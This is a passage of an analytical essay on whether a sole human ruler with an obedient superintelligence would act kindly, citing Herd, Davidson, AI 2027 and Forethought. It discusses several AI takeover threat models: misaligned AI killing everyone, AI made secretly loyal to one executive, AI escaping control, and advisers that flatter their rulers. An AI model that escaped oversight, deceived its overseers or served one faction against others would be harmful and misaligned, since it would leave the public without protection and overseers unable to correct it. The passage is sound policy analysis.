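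The AI would also influence what the ruler came to believe. Herd thinks that reflecting with an honest adviser would lead most people to roughly the same view, which he calls libertarian utilitarianism. A ruler who held it would leave others free and try to make them happy, while keeping a great deal for himself. The reader who raised the three-year-old replied that a differently trained AI could lead the same ruler to Confucianism, Christianity or a newly invented ideology. If so, the engineers who trained the AI might shape the future more than the ruler.

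cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser at all. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he writes, and the US government had just demanded an AI that would not restrict it. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic for flattery, so the comparison is loose. Herd argues that a superintelligence would flatter a ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. But he concedes in a note that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this habit will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. A ruler who gave that order would lose the honest advice that Herd expects to improve him.

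### How much a rich ruler would give away

Much of the hope that a sole ruler would be benevolent rests on the idea that generosity would cost him almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that the world may become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity would let even the poor live like kings.

Suppose a ruler has wealth W, keeps c and gives g to everyone else. He puts weight a on others and 1 − a on himself, and his satisfaction is

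(1 − a) ln c + a ln g.

The logarithm means he always wants more, but each doubling of what he keeps halves the value of the next dollar to him. He does best when the last dollar he keeps is worth as much to him as the last dollar he gives, which happens when (1 − a)/c = a/g. Since c + g = W, this gives g = aW, so he gives away the share a however rich he is.

A nearly selfish ruler with a = 0.001, whose machines produce 1,000 times today's world output, would give everyone else an amount equal to today's world output. Divided equally, that would be about $14,000 a year per person, roughly today's average output per person. Giving everyone what the average American produces now would require an a of about 0.006.

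The result changes if his own appetite never levels off, so that his thousandth palace pleases him as much as his first. His satisfaction is (1 − a)c + a ln g, and he gives away a/(1 − a), which does not depend on W. With wealth measured in today's world outputs, this is about $14 a year for each person. The exact sum depends on the unit, but in any unit the gift stops growing as he gets richer. A ruler who tired of luxury faster than the logarithm implies would be far more generous.

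The table shows what others receive when a = 0.001, in multiples of today's world output.

| Ruler's wealth | His appetite never levels off | Each doubling halves the value of his next dollar | Each doubling quarters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 382 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 969,000 |

If a = 0, every figure in the table becomes zero. If a is negative, because the ruler enjoys other people's suffering, great wealth lets the ruler harm them with little sacrifice, just as it lets a kind ruler help them.

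It is hard to say which column describes real people. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy, which suggests the right-hand column. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one writer argues that people's wants never end because they keep counting more things as basic needs. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity. A ruler with rivals comes closest to the first column, since he may want to spend every extra dollar on weapons. This explains much of the disagreement between Herd and cousin_it, who expects competition at the top to consume any amount of wealth. The argument from cheap generosity works best for a ruler who has defeated all his rivals.

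The size of *a* is uncertain too. Herd thinks few people give exactly nothing to strangers, but more than a third of players in dictator games give nothing. A small *a* also achieves little until the ruler is immensely rich. 80,000 Hours reports that the three richest men together own around $1 trillion and that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If those three men gave away 0.1% of their wealth, each of the 800 million would receive a single payment of a little over a dollar.

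In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the argument that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to leave us that sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would not send. Yudkowsky argues that trade would not protect people either. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was worth more to them than anything its owners could sell. He is writing about AI systems that escape human control, but his reasoning also applies to a ruler who is completely indifferent to people (a = 0). A human ruler is less likely to be that indifferent than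 an alien machine.

Even a generous ruler might not be generous to us. The "others" in the model are unspecified, and he might prefer new beings, as cousin_it fears. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought that rulers want love, respect or fear from other humans and would not be satisfied with a machine's imitation. Another replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and braver than any human, so an uncaring dictator might replace his human company with them.

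Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason why several mildly generous people might do more good than one. Suppose 1,000 rich people each value a dollar spent on ending poverty at one cent, whoever spends it. None of them would give a dollar alone. If they all agree to give a dollar, the thousand dollars spent is worth ten dollars to each of them. A sole ruler with the same values has nobody to make this agreement with, so he gives nothing. Forethought's conclusion is tentative, and it holds only if powerful people can make and keep bargains with one another.

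### The kind of person who seizes power

The model treats a ruler's a as a random draw from the population. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that it would not be, because people vary widely in how kind they are, and those willing to take over the world are more likely to be callous, self-obsessed and manipulative. Some humans also hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

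Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 is malevolent. If malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to seize power, about 9% of those who seize it will be malevolent. If they are 50 times as likely, the share is about a third. Herd's highest estimate for a horrible outcome, 10%, therefore allows for only a moderate selection effect.

Davidson concedes part of Herd's argument. Callous people often harm others because they gain something by it, and a world leader with very advanced technology and abundant resources has less to gain. Such a person might behave more morally once his power was secure. This concession applies to selfish people but not to those who enjoy cruelty or want revenge.

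He also doubts that a willingness to seize power reveals much about what a person or an AI wants in the long run. Someone with excellent plans for the world may refuse because he respects the law and other people's freedom, while someone else may go ahead because he has good plans and no such scruples. The people who seize power are therefore selected most strongly for lacking respect for rules, so such a ruler might have kind intentions and still ignore what people wanted for themselves.

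He might also be reckless. 80,000 Hours points out that people who fear an AI might turn on them will be less willing to use it to seize power. Those who still tried would be people who trusted the system too much or did not care about the danger. Someone who wins power by a coup is therefore less likely to be careful, even if he would be free to take more care afterwards.

Someone who took power reluctantly might be kinder and more careful, but may be hard to recognise beforehand, since a plotter would also claim to be reluctant.

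In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His reason is that companies train AI to be honest and kind, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Several commenters objected that training often gives AI goals its makers did not intend. Davidson acknowledges that a takeover would itself be evidence that the training had failed.

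### The committee in AI 2027

A small group might be safer than one person. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government combines the leading American AI projects under a fictional company called OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch the AI misbehaving and make it safe. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

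The committee members now hold power over the fate of humanity. Fortunately, they use it well and release the superintelligence to the public. No court or voter forces them to, and the scenario's assumptions would also have allowed them to use that power badly.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is weak evidence that such a committee would be benevolent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any result. They found the slowdown ending harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, and a kind committee was part of what that outcome required. They say that the scenario is not a recommendation and that they hope nothing like it happens.

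The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, later raised further doubts on its blog. It published a story in which a chief executive takes over by making AI secretly loyal to him. The project noted in its introduction that this had not quite happened in *AI 2027*, although company leaders would be in a good position to do it. A reader asked what would happen if the committee members fought among themselves. Another exchange on the blog concerned how to make a superintelligence obey even one person. Nobody knows how to do this, but every argument about obedient superintelligence assumes that someone has solved the problem.

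Suppose a committee has ten members, each with an independent 5% chance of being malevolent. The chance that six or more are malevolent is about three in a million, so a committee that always decides by majority is very safe. But if any member could seize control of the AI, the relevant risk is that at least one is malevolent. The chance of that is 40%, eight times the chance that a single ruler is malevolent. Herd's preference for a small group makes sense only if the AI refuses to help one member against the others.

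In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes the future they would prefer. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it in their introduction to an interview about the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement in AI, and each can verify that the other complies. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of safety work in which people spread the technology's power widely and keep its effects reversible. Rodriguez and Cox say the earlier scenario ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so they do not treat the kind committee as a success. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would also force AI companies to be more transparent and would divide power among more companies and countries.

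### Mistakes a kind ruler could make permanent

A ruler could want the best for everyone and be wrong about what that is. cousin_it imagines a well-meaning ruler who puts gay people through conversion therapy, or who tries to remake human nature as Soviet ideologists hoped to do. Herd's examples include ignoring the suffering of conscious AI, erasing cultures and halting moral progress.

Herd expects few such mistakes to last. People defended slavery and factory farming partly because they profited from them, and a ruler who didn't need profit would have less reason to deceive himself. He would also have centuries to grow bored or curious.

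But people have held on to moral mistakes that brought them no profit. England punished sex between men for centuries, though hardly anyone gained financially from it. In 1957 a government committee recommended legalising it in private between consenting adults. Campaigners pressed for another ten years before Parliament did so, for men over 21 in England and Wales. Many supporters of the old law were comfortable and secure and never changed their minds. The law changed because people who disagreed with them had votes, newspapers and seats in Parliament. Under a sole ruler, only he would have to be persuaded, but if he refused, nobody else could change the law.

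80,000 Hours concedes that a ruler who cared about finding the right answer might think harder about morality than a divided society would. But he would still draw on a narrow range of experience and might miss things that people unlike him would notice.

How much a ruler's mistake would matter depends on how hard it is to create a very good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from an earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a ruler who got nearly everything right could still lose most of that value, for example by treating humans wonderfully and forgetting about animals. Forethought does not conclude that a great future is unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people build aeroplanes all the time because they aim to. By the same reasoning, it matters a great deal whether the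 people in charge are aiming at the right thing.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that when fewer people hold power, fewer moral views influence the future. Suppose one person in ten has the right views and nobody knows who. If a random person rules alone, the right views have a 10% chance of deciding everything and a 90% chance of counting for nothing. If everyone has an equal share of power, people with the right views are sure to hold a tenth of it. They can then trade, conceding what matters less to them to get what matters most. If a share s of the power achieves √s of the possible good, the lone ruler achieves 10% on average and the divided world achieves about 32%.

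The advantage of a divided world disappears if people cannot trade, or if they fight instead. A divided world also gives power to people with terrible views, who may be willing to give up a lot to get terrible things. Forethought accepts that moral diversity has drawbacks as well as benefits.

A kind ruler who knew he might be wrong could protect people against his own mistakes by letting critics speak, avoiding irreversible decisions, and promising to give up power after a fixed time. Herd thinks a ruler with secure power would be unlikely to commit himself to a fixed future, because that would mean giving up some of his freedom. This makes him less likely to deliberately make his mistakes permanent, but also less likely to bind himself to step down, so any promise to do so would not be credible.
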